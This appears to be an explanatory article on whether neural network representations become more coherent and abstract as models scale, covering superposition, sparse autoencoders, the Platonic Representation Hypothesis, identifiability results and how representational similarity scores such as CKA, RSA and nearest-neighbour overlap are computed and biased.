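# Do neural network representations become more coherent and abstract as models grow, and how is coherence measured?

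## What it means for a network's representations to be coherent or abstract

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on example data until the outputs are right. Chatbots use neural networks called language models, which take a text and compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. The pattern of activations that an input produces at a given layer is the network's representation of that input. These representations form as a by-product of training for good output, without engineers designing them.

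Larger networks trained on more data generally produce better output. People disagree about whether they also organise what they have learned in a more unified and abstract way, partly because the word "coherent" covers at least five different properties.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard definition of a representation as a function that assigns a vector of n numbers to each input. Each vector is a point in n-dimensional space, where n is in the thousands for a large language model. If two inputs have points close together at a given layer, the network barely distinguishes between them at that layer.

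Reading such a vector one number (one neuron) at a time often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, or sometimes a single unit, that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as being in French. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates superposition with five features in a plane, drawn as arrows pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are active together, the activation is the sum of their arrows, and projecting it onto either arrow gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, is interference, and it does little harm as long as few features are active at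 once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to compress a long vector into a shorter one and then recover it. A purely linear network can do no better than keep the directions in which the data vary most, but with a slight nonlinearity, the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

The simplest tool for finding out what a representation contains is a linear probe, a basic classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation could use. This doesn't show that the network uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats interventions, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect on the output, as the way to answer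 that question.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find features the experimenter didn't think to look for. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and g typically sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of f at zero, and the few active entries are the candidate features. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce what a component of the network computes from its input, rather than the input itself (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025). A cross-layer transcoder does this across all the network's layers, so researchers can trace how features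 at one layer affect features at later ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another on a given prompt, pruned to the parts that mattered most. The transcoder only approximates the model, and they report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Learned dictionaries of features like this one may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that raw neurons, read at the right point inside a layer, gave explanations about as compact as autoencoder features did on a test of subject-verb agreement. They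 also note that learned dictionaries sometimes split one concept over several entries, so the number of "features for smallness" found in a model depends partly on the tool used.

### Abstraction

A representation is abstract to the degree that it preserves the meaning that inputs share and does not vary with their surface form. If "the opposite of small" and its French translation produce nearly the same vector at some layer, the representation at that layer is abstract with respect to language. It may still be sensitive to word order, spelling or the topic of the surrounding text, so anyone who calls a representation abstract should specify which surface changes they mean.

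Invariance alone is not enough, because a network that gave every input the same vector would be perfectly invariant but useless. The vectors for "small" and "petit" have to be close together, while those for "small" and "hot" stay apart. A language model also can't be abstract in every layer, because it has to process French text at its input and produce it at its output. Abstraction should therefore appear mainly in the middle layers. Consistent with this, Lindsey and colleagues found that features near the input and output of the models they studied were highly specific to one language.

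### Five senses of coherence, in one example

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts with the same meaning, asking for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. This example is simple enough to illustrate all five senses of coherence.

*Agreement between separately trained models.* Suppose a researcher feeds the antonym prompts and a few hundred other sentences to two separately trained models. The axes of the two spaces will not match, so comparing the vectors number by number is pointless, but the researcher can check whether the sentences close to "the opposite of small" in one model are also close to it in the other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that this agreement grows as models scale. Agreement can be measured across all pairs of sentences or only among close neighbours. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational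 Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) correlated the distances between sentences in one language model with the distances in another. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from web text, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Two models could both place the antonym question far from questions about capital cities and still disagree about whether its nearest neighbour is "the opposite of tiny" or "the opposite of short".

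*One shared code for a concept* is a property of a single model. The test here is whether the English, French and Chinese prompts activate the same features for smallness and oppositeness. In Haiku they mostly did. Of 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 remained in the pruned graphs for all three, so the features that most influenced the output varied considerably with the language. English was also privileged, with more direct connections from the shared features to English output words. The same question applies across scripts and across modalities, such as a picture of something small and a caption describing it.

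*One reusable mechanism per ability.* A model that represents "small" the same way across languages might still get from "small" to "large" in different ways. It might use a single operation for all opposites, or a separate routine for each language or each pair of words. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the antonym features and inserting synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. This is good evidence for an operation that does not depend on language, although they had to insert the synonym features at six times their natural strength. Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym task with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 54 prompts covering nine languages and six adjectives. They found neurons for the language, for the word asked about and for the quality at issue (size, speed or temperature),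 but no single neuron that marked the antonym relation throughout. This does not rule out a shared operation spread over many neurons, but the evidence for a shared operation comes from one model and one method.

*Compactness* concerns how many dimensions the representations use. If the vectors for a thousand antonym prompts, in a layer with thousands of dimensions, vary almost entirely along a handful of directions, perhaps one for language and a few for the quality at issue, the representation is compact. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the activations of trained networks lay near curved surfaces whose dimension could be orders of magnitude smaller than the layer's width. In that work, the dimension at the last hidden layer also strongly predicted accuracy on new data. However, a low dimension is not necessarily a good sign, because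 a network can also reach it by discarding distinctions it needs.

*Consistency of answers* is the only one of the five that needs no access to the model's internals. You ask the question in each language and check whether the model answers "large", "grand" and "大". This is easy for antonyms but harder for facts, as Manev (2026) found in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* with four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. He sampled answers repeatedly in six languages and measured how much the distributions of answers differed, on a scale where zero means identical. The average distance between two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. Some questions had more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of a person with two passports, so not every difference is an error.

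### Having one sense without another

None of these properties guarantees the others. The clearest documented example is a model that has a shared code across languages but gives inconsistent answers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2, an older Meta model, for the capital of Canada in Chinese. When they translated its middle-layer activations into words, they found the correct answer, "Ottawa", in English, but the final output was the Chinese for "Toronto". The failure came in the last layers, where the model converts the shared concept into the language of the prompt. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports the same kind of failure and a second kind, in which the right intermediate answer never forms.

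Conversely, a model could answer the antonym question correctly in three languages by memorising three answers, with no shared code or reusable operation behind them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that something like this can happen in very small networks. Two of them had the same output but very different internals.

Two models' representations can agree even if neither model has a code shared across languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned from a single language and so had no such code. Their representations still agreed much more for matching sentences than for shuffled pairs. A model could also have a shared code without a single mechanism, for example if the same "small" feature fed one antonym routine in English and a different one in Chinese.

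### Size, training data and capability

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, uses "scale" to cover model capacity, dataset size and computing resources. Here it means only the size of the model: its number of parameters, width and depth. The amount of training data and the model's capability, meaning how well it performs, are separate quantities. In practice all three rise together, because laboratories usually train larger models on more text, and the resulting models usually perform better.

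The best-known evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who grouped 78 vision models by how well they did on a set of visual tasks and ordered language models by how well they predicted a sample of web text. In both cases, the better models agreed more with other models. But the vision models also differed in architecture, training objective and data, so ranking them by performance doesn't show which of those differences produced the agreement. If it came mostly from the data, training a larger network on the same data would not increase agreement much.

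Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tried to separate the factors statistically. They took 30 representations, measured agreement for all 435 pairs, and regressed it on size, depth, width, training data, objective and year of release. Pairs agreed more when even the less-trained model had seen a lot of data, and when both models were recent. The predictors are correlated and the largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the regression is at best suggestive about size. For the single-language models, agreement also rose clearly above the shuffled baseline as the amount of training text increased.

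A cleaner design holds the data fixed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared three families of language models with different architectures (Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4), all trained on the same text collection with the same tokens. Agreement between families still grew with size, so data cannot be the whole explanation. However, across 74 pairs of models, those that agreed more also tended to differ more in their ability to retrieve a fact from a long text (a rank correlation of 0.48, or 0.30 after allowing for size). Even this design does not separate size from general capability, since a larger model trained on the same text normally predicts it better. Separating them would require models of different sizes that perform equally well.

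### The dispute

Kumar and colleagues, who are critics of the view, use "representational optimism" to mean the belief that, with more data and computing power, good representations "naturally develop on their own". They concede that people rarely state this belief outright. It is understandable, because it is hard to see how a model could keep improving at thousands of different tasks while its internal organisation stayed a mess. But Kumar and colleagues argue that a model can perform well with what they call fractured entangled representations, in which one concept is split into redundant pieces and unrelated concepts interfere with each other. They compare this to spaghetti code, software that works but repeats the same logic in many places. As an example, they cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same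 sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such symptoms fade in larger models, which an optimist would take as the problem going away, but reply that the disorder may persist even when it no longer shows in the model's behaviour. Sheppard and colleagues made the same argument again in November 2026.

Optimists and critics often address different questions. Optimists usually cite evidence of agreement between models and of shared codes, while critics are mostly concerned with whether networks have reusable mechanisms. Two networks could agree closely on which inputs are similar even if both compute their answers through tangled mechanisms with little reuse.

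## Theoretical reasons to expect shared representations at scale, and reasons to doubt them

The most developed theoretical case for growing coherence concerns agreement between separately trained models. In the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives converge on one "shared statistical model of reality" as they scale. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as networks are trained on photographs and sentences rather than on the events that produced them. The hypothesis claims both that good models come to represent the world in the same way and that what they share reflects the world itself, rather than some feature common to current training methods. One could accept the first claim and reject the second, and measurements on trained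 models, some of which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes, bear mainly on the first. Theory is needed to explain why convergence should happen and to predict whether it would continue.

### Three arguments for convergence

Huh and colleagues first argue that the more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations will work, because each task and each training example rules some out. A representation used only to separate cats from dogs can discard almost all other information in a picture, but it must keep more if it also has to support questions about breed, pose and lighting. Predicting the next token amounts to a very large number of tasks, since finishing a sentence may require grammar, geography or arithmetic. Training on broader data should therefore leave fewer ways for models' representations to differ. This argument is about data and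 tasks rather than model size, since a larger network trained on the same text faces the same constraints as a smaller one.

Only the capacity argument concerns size directly. It assumes that a given objective has a single best representation. A small network can express only a limited range of functions, which may not include the best one, so two small networks of different design will learn different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so with enough data and good optimisation, two of them should both reach the optimum and end up alike. If many internal organisations achieve the same lowest loss (the error that training minimises), however, a larger network can express more of them, and two large networks may still differ.

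Huh and colleagues concede that two models can fit the training data identically and still differ inside, and that a billion-parameter model could in principle detect dogs in a needlessly complicated way. They use the simplicity argument to explain why models might still converge. They argue that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in bigger models. Some of this pressure is deliberate, such as weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, but some seems to arise without any explicit penalty.

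For internal organisation, this last argument matters most, but it is also the vaguest of the three. "Simple" can describe the function a network computes or the way the network computes it. The spaghetti code that Kumar and colleagues worry about may compute a very simple function, and a bias towards simple functions would not remove the duplicated routines.

### Deriving convergence from co-occurrence

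Huh and colleagues also give a derivation for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each medium, such as pictures or text, turns events into observations by a fixed one-to-one rule, so every event has exactly one picture and no two events share a picture. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some from moments picked at random, and has to tell the two kinds apart. It assigns a vector f(x) to each observation x and scores a pair (a, b) by the inner product f(a)·f(b), which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

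The odds that a pair came from nearby moments depend on how often that pair turns up among nearby pairs, P(a, b), compared with how often it turns up among random ones, P(a)P(b). The best possible score is the logarithm of this ratio, plus a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If lightning and thunder each make up 1% of observations, they would make up 0.01% of nearby pairs by chance. If they actually make up 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the PMI, which is the natural log of that ratio, is about 3.9. Unrelated events have a PMI of zero.

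Because the rule is one-to-one, pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do sentences. The PMI table is therefore the same for all three. If an image learner and a text learner both reach their optimum, their tables of inner products will be the same up to a constant, so the distances between corresponding points will also be the same, even though neither learner was trained on the other's data.

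The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they are strong. Not every table of numbers can be written as inner products of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that this table can be if each event recurs near itself often enough and no two different events occur together more often than chance. Thunder and lightning, for example, would violate the second condition. Huh and colleagues call the요구 condition "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed. An exact match may also need as many dimensions as there are events. Chatbots are trained to predict tokens rather than to sort pairs, although Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive learners pick up similar statistics. Network size matters to the argument only through the assumption that the network can reach the optimum.

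"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea on colours. It computes the PMI between colours from 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart in small photographs, and measures the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. When arranged in three dimensions, both sets of colours roughly resembled a standard colour space built to match human perception. Colours are a favourable case because there are few of them and both pictures and words cover them well.

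Images and text usually don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which the information shared by the two inputs and the capacity of each model limit how far agreement can rise. In line with this, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language models' vectors for the captions and vision models' vectors for the images. They also limit the hypothesis to systems trained for many tasks, and accept that some convergence may come from researchers' shared preferences and hardware. Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

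*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a separate objection to the claim that representations converge to a "model of reality". It points out that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The PMI table is a partial answer, because vectors can reproduce it, but it records only how often pairs of events occur together, which is much less than "model of reality" suggests. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis as an assumption that one hidden space generates all observations, with a separate generator for each domain. This version is more precise, but it takes the common source for granted. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even perfect agreement would not establish what the shared vectors represent.

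### Whether good outputs fix the internal organisation

The capacity argument needs good outputs to go with one internal organisation, or at least a narrow range of them. Identifiability theory studies this question: if two models give the same outputs, how different can they be inside? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

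p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the input's vector at the last layer, g(y) is a learned vector for each possible output, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. This covers most language models and image classifiers. Earlier work had shown that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the whole space, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. The outputs alone then determine the last layer, up to a linear map. This is a real point in favour of convergence, although a linear map can stretch the space and so change which inputs are nearest neighbours.

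Two trained models never give exactly the same probabilities in practice, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Their construction can be pictured as classes arranged around a circle. The first model gives each class an output vector of length ρ in a different direction and places the inputs of that class nearby. The second model does the same with the classes in a different order. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same correct class, so their outputs become indistinguishable, but the two arrangements remain as different as before. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

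When each input has one correct label, models can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still organise their representations differently. In language, more than one next token is plausible, and a model has to get their relative probabilities right, which limits these differences. But Nielsen and colleagues note that only a few tokens are plausible after most texts, so representations can still differ a lot.

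They saw something similar in trained networks. Two runs of the same image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. This example is weaker than the theorem because the networks had to squeeze ten classes into two dimensions, where each class has few neighbours, and the two networks' output probabilities were quite far apart. It shows only that two networks can perform almost equally well and still organise the classes differently.

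Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between output distributions that does limit how different the representations can be. It accounts for the log-probabilities of unlikely outputs, which barely affect ordinary loss. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for this limit to apply. In another experiment, they trained 20 networks at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 units, on a toy classification task. Wider networks were closer to one another by this distance and had more similar representations. Because the task stayed the same, this is direct evidence that size has an effect, though in tiny networks with two-dimensional representations.

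All of these results concern the last layer. Identifiability for earlier layers is an open problem, and those layers would contain most of the reusable mechanisms whose existence critics doubt.

Even if low loss leaves many organisations open, the training procedure might still favour one of them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a case where it does, first proved in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The case concerns deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes the representation there but not the output, so almost all of the lowest-loss solutions have different representations. However, the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, updates the parameters in steps of finite size on random batches of data, which to a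 first approximation adds a penalty on the size of the gradients. Among the lowest-loss solutions, this penalty selects those whose representations are identical up to rotation and scaling, even when the networks differ in depth and width and are trained on differently encoded versions of the same inputs.

The mechanism in this proof is none of the three that Huh and colleagues proposed, although the result looks like strong support for the hypothesis. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler than another in that sense. Width has to reach a minimum set by the task, but extra width has no effect. Ziyin and Chuang also list six ways to break the result, including training on data with features that only one of the networks sees. Weight decay breaks it too, whereas the simplicity argument predicted that weight decay would help. In this model,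 every layer also agrees with every other layer, even within a single network, because the middle layers contribute almost nothing to the computation. Layers in real language models differ more, as the contrast between Haiku's outer and middle layers showed. The proof therefore shows that training can favour agreement that the loss does not require, but it gives no reason to expect more agreement from larger models.

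### Width and interference between features

According to the theory of superposition, features overlap less in wider layers. When many features share a layer of width m, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. The typical overlap is therefore about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.016 at 4,000, compared with 0.31 between neighbouring features in the pentagon example.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition helps explain why larger language models have lower loss. They adapted the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has a compressed layer of m dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss depended on how common the dropped features were, and it followed a power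 law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the network kept all the features and let them overlap. The loss came mainly from interference between features and fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They compared this with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91 (± 0.04), close to the predicted −1.

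The match is good, but Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model mathematically, and tokens are only a stand-in for the abstract features of interest. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, beyond the range they analysed, where developers seem to enlarge models mainly by adding layers. A more basic limitation for the question of coherence is that random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so falling overlap shows that a model has more room but not how it uses that room. Extra width should reduce the interference that Kumar and colleagues complain of, but it also leaves more space for redundant copies of a concept.

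### Whether better models are easier to read

If larger models settled on cleaner abstractions, one might also expect people to recognise more easily what the models' features respond to. This ease of recognition is not one of the five senses of coherence, because a concept could be perfectly unified inside a model and still mean nothing to a person.

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah once drew this expectation as a curve showing how easy models are to understand as they get stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) includes the curve and an interpretation of Olah's views. On this curve, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", where they lack the capacity for the right concept and use a tangle of partial rules instead. Models stronger than these are easier to understand because their concepts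 become crisp. Beyond human level, models become harder to understand again as they come to rely on concepts that people don't have.

In a later comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah described the curve as a vague intuition he had drawn for a talk in about 2017. He based it on vision models. A network without a hidden layer that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet, a larger image classifier from 2012, is noticeably clearer, and its successor InceptionV1 is clearer still. He offered several possible explanations besides confused abstractions, including less superposition in the later models and less overfitting (memorising the quirks of the training data). In the same post, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that language models do not fit the pattern, because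 one-layer models are easier to interpret than large ones. The curve could still be right if one-layer models are on its first slope and today's large models are still in the valley. But because it can fit either result, it is hard to test unless someone specifies where the valley ends.

The best-known test is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which studied nine vision models. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units.

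Participants scored about 80% with natural images for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, although the models' own accuracy at classifying images varied from about 60% to 85%. Even the 80% overstates how easy the models were to interpret, because the new images were the most extreme examples available. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme ones for two of the models, scores fell sharply.

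The test had two weaknesses as evidence about scale. Its largest model was tiny by the standards of language models, and it examined single units, which superposition can make unreadable even if the underlying features are clear. Other measurements are slightly more favorable to larger models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which scored units automatically, found that smaller and weaker convolutional networks (an older type of vision model that includes AlexNet and GoogLeNet) were usually less interpretable, which fits Olah's original observations. Vision transformers, a newer design, also tended to score low.

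Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a third problem, in the task itself. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but for two of the 2023 models they still scored 60.0% (ResNet-50) and 53.6% (ViT-B/32), apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. If these scores are used as baselines, ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above, which reverses the order of the two models.

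They then designed a new test that used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers, of which two were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images and four were widely used general-purpose models. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger classifier scored 86, and the four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks, but it correlated strongly (0.91 for the clicking task) with how localized a feature's response was within the image.

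Six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation with performance. The study also provides little evidence about size, because five of the six models were about equally large. In the one direct comparison, between the two classifiers, the larger did better on the clicking task (86 against 80) and people's descriptions agreed more, but the descriptions did not fit the images better. Colin and colleagues do show that a more capable model can have less readable features, and that readability depends a good deal on how the model was trained.

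*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), from Guide Labs, a developer with a product to promote, gives more favourable results. It reports that larger language models detect human-labelled concepts more accurately and separate them more cleanly from the other concepts they learn, and that more training data brings the concepts closer to their human labels. Formulas that treat parameters and data separately explained between 62% and 94% of the variation between the company's models. But these models contain a special module for concepts, and their training data is labelled using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Training rewards the models for detecting the labelled concepts and keeping them apart from the rest. The results therefore show that larger networks are better at learning readable concepts when they are explicitly trained to do so, which ordinary training does not do.

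## How agreement and abstraction are measured

Theories of convergence predict that larger models will represent the same inputs more similarly. To test this, a researcher runs the same n inputs through two models and records the activation vectors at one layer of each. The vectors from model A form a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and those from model B form a table Y. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not, and one table may be wider than the other. A similarity score reduces the two tables to a single number. The choice of score matters because some scores rise with model size even when the two models have nothing in common.

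### What should count as the same representation

Some differences between the tables, such as the order of the neurons, are irrelevant. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered which other differences a similarity score should ignore. One option is a score that stays the same under any invertible linear map, since the next layer can undo such a map.

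Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that stay the same under any invertible linear map. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a map can turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into any other, so every pair of models gets the same score. These scores also discard information, because networks trained from different random starts tend to have activations that vary most along similar directions, and a linear map can shrink those directions to almost nothing. The researchers concluded that a score should stay the same under rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not under uneven stretching.

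This is a judgement about what matters, and it means that a score of this kind can show a difference between models that behave identically, because identical outputs fix the last layer only up to a linear map. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating or rescaling a feature also changes the most popular score, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), although the information in the layer stays the same. Critics of the optimistic view worry about redundant copies of a concept, and CKA would simply give a duplicated concept more weight.

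### Four scores and a case where they disagree

*Linear CKA* starts by subtracting each column's mean. The product XXᵀ is then an n-by-n table of dot products between inputs, and YYᵀ is the same for model B. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. An equivalent formula uses the neurons directly:

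CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with large dot products in one model also have large dot products in the other. Inputs far from the average have the largest dot products, so a few of them can dominate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reviews attacks that raised or lowered CKA at will without changing how the network behaved.

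*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j) over all pairs i < j

A high score means that pairs of inputs rank in a similar order, from most to least alike, in the two models. The score depends partly on how the researcher defines distance. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. Unlike straight-line distance, this measure can change when the space is rotated.

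*Procrustes distance* asks how closely one set of points can be laid over the other by rotation and reflection. For two centred tables of equal width, it is

d(X, Y) = minimum over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖

To turn this into a similarity, one can use 1 − d/‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can fall below zero.

*The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* uses only the identities of close neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, and N_Y(i) is the same for model B, the score is

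mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model include, on average, three of its ten nearest in the other.

A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose model A places six words on a line, with "small" and "petit" at 0 and 1, "hot" and "chaud" at 10 and 11, and "fast" and "rapide" at 20 and 21. Model B has the same layout, but with the last two pairs swapped.

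| Score | Changes that leave it the same | Result for the six words |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | 1.00 |
| RSA (straight-line distance) | Rotation, uniform scaling, and any stretching that keeps the order of distances | 0.32 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.25 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | Rotation and reflection | 0.00 |

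The models match perfectly on which words are translations of each other but differ in how they arrange the three meanings, so the scores differ even though none is wrong. Representations can also match in their overall arrangement but differ in which points are close neighbours, as Wu and Khosla showed in a simulation with 20 points in five clusters. When they kept the clusters in place but shuffled the points within each one, RSA over all pairs was 0.93, while RSA restricted to the nearest neighbours was −0.16.

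### Why wider models look more alike

Linear CKA has a more serious problem for claims about scale, because it gives wide layers a positive score even when they are unrelated. Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, filled with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, so it averages 0 but its square averages n. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of all d² entries, which is about nd².

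The bottom of the formula has the same contribution from pairs of different neurons, about nd². It also has d diagonal entries, where a neuron is multiplied by itself. Each of these is about n, so together their squares add dn². Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d) = r / (1 + r), where r = d/n.

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models therefore score about 0.11 if their layers have 128 neurons, 0.5 if they have 1,024 and 0.8 if they have 4,096. Lowering the 0.8 score to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs. Raw CKA could rise steeply with model size even if the models had learned nothing in common.

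In a very wide layer, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so nearly every dot product between two different inputs in the n-by-n tables is close to zero. Only the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, are large. This is true for both models, so their tables look alike. Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper, corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal entries and adjusting the remaining terms. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with others that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose towards 1 as the number of features grew, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

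They found the same effect in real data. They compared two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was close to zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched fMRI data.

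The formula r/(1 + r) assumes that all neurons vary independently and by the same amount. Neurons in trained networks don't, so the relevant count is closer to the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses, which can be much smaller than its width. The figures above are therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction for any particular model.

The neighbour score avoids the problem almost entirely. If two models are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in one model are random with respect to its k neighbours in the other, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours among n inputs is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01 at any width. RSA's expected score for unrelated data is also close to zero at any width. However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that Procrustes similarity drifts with width.

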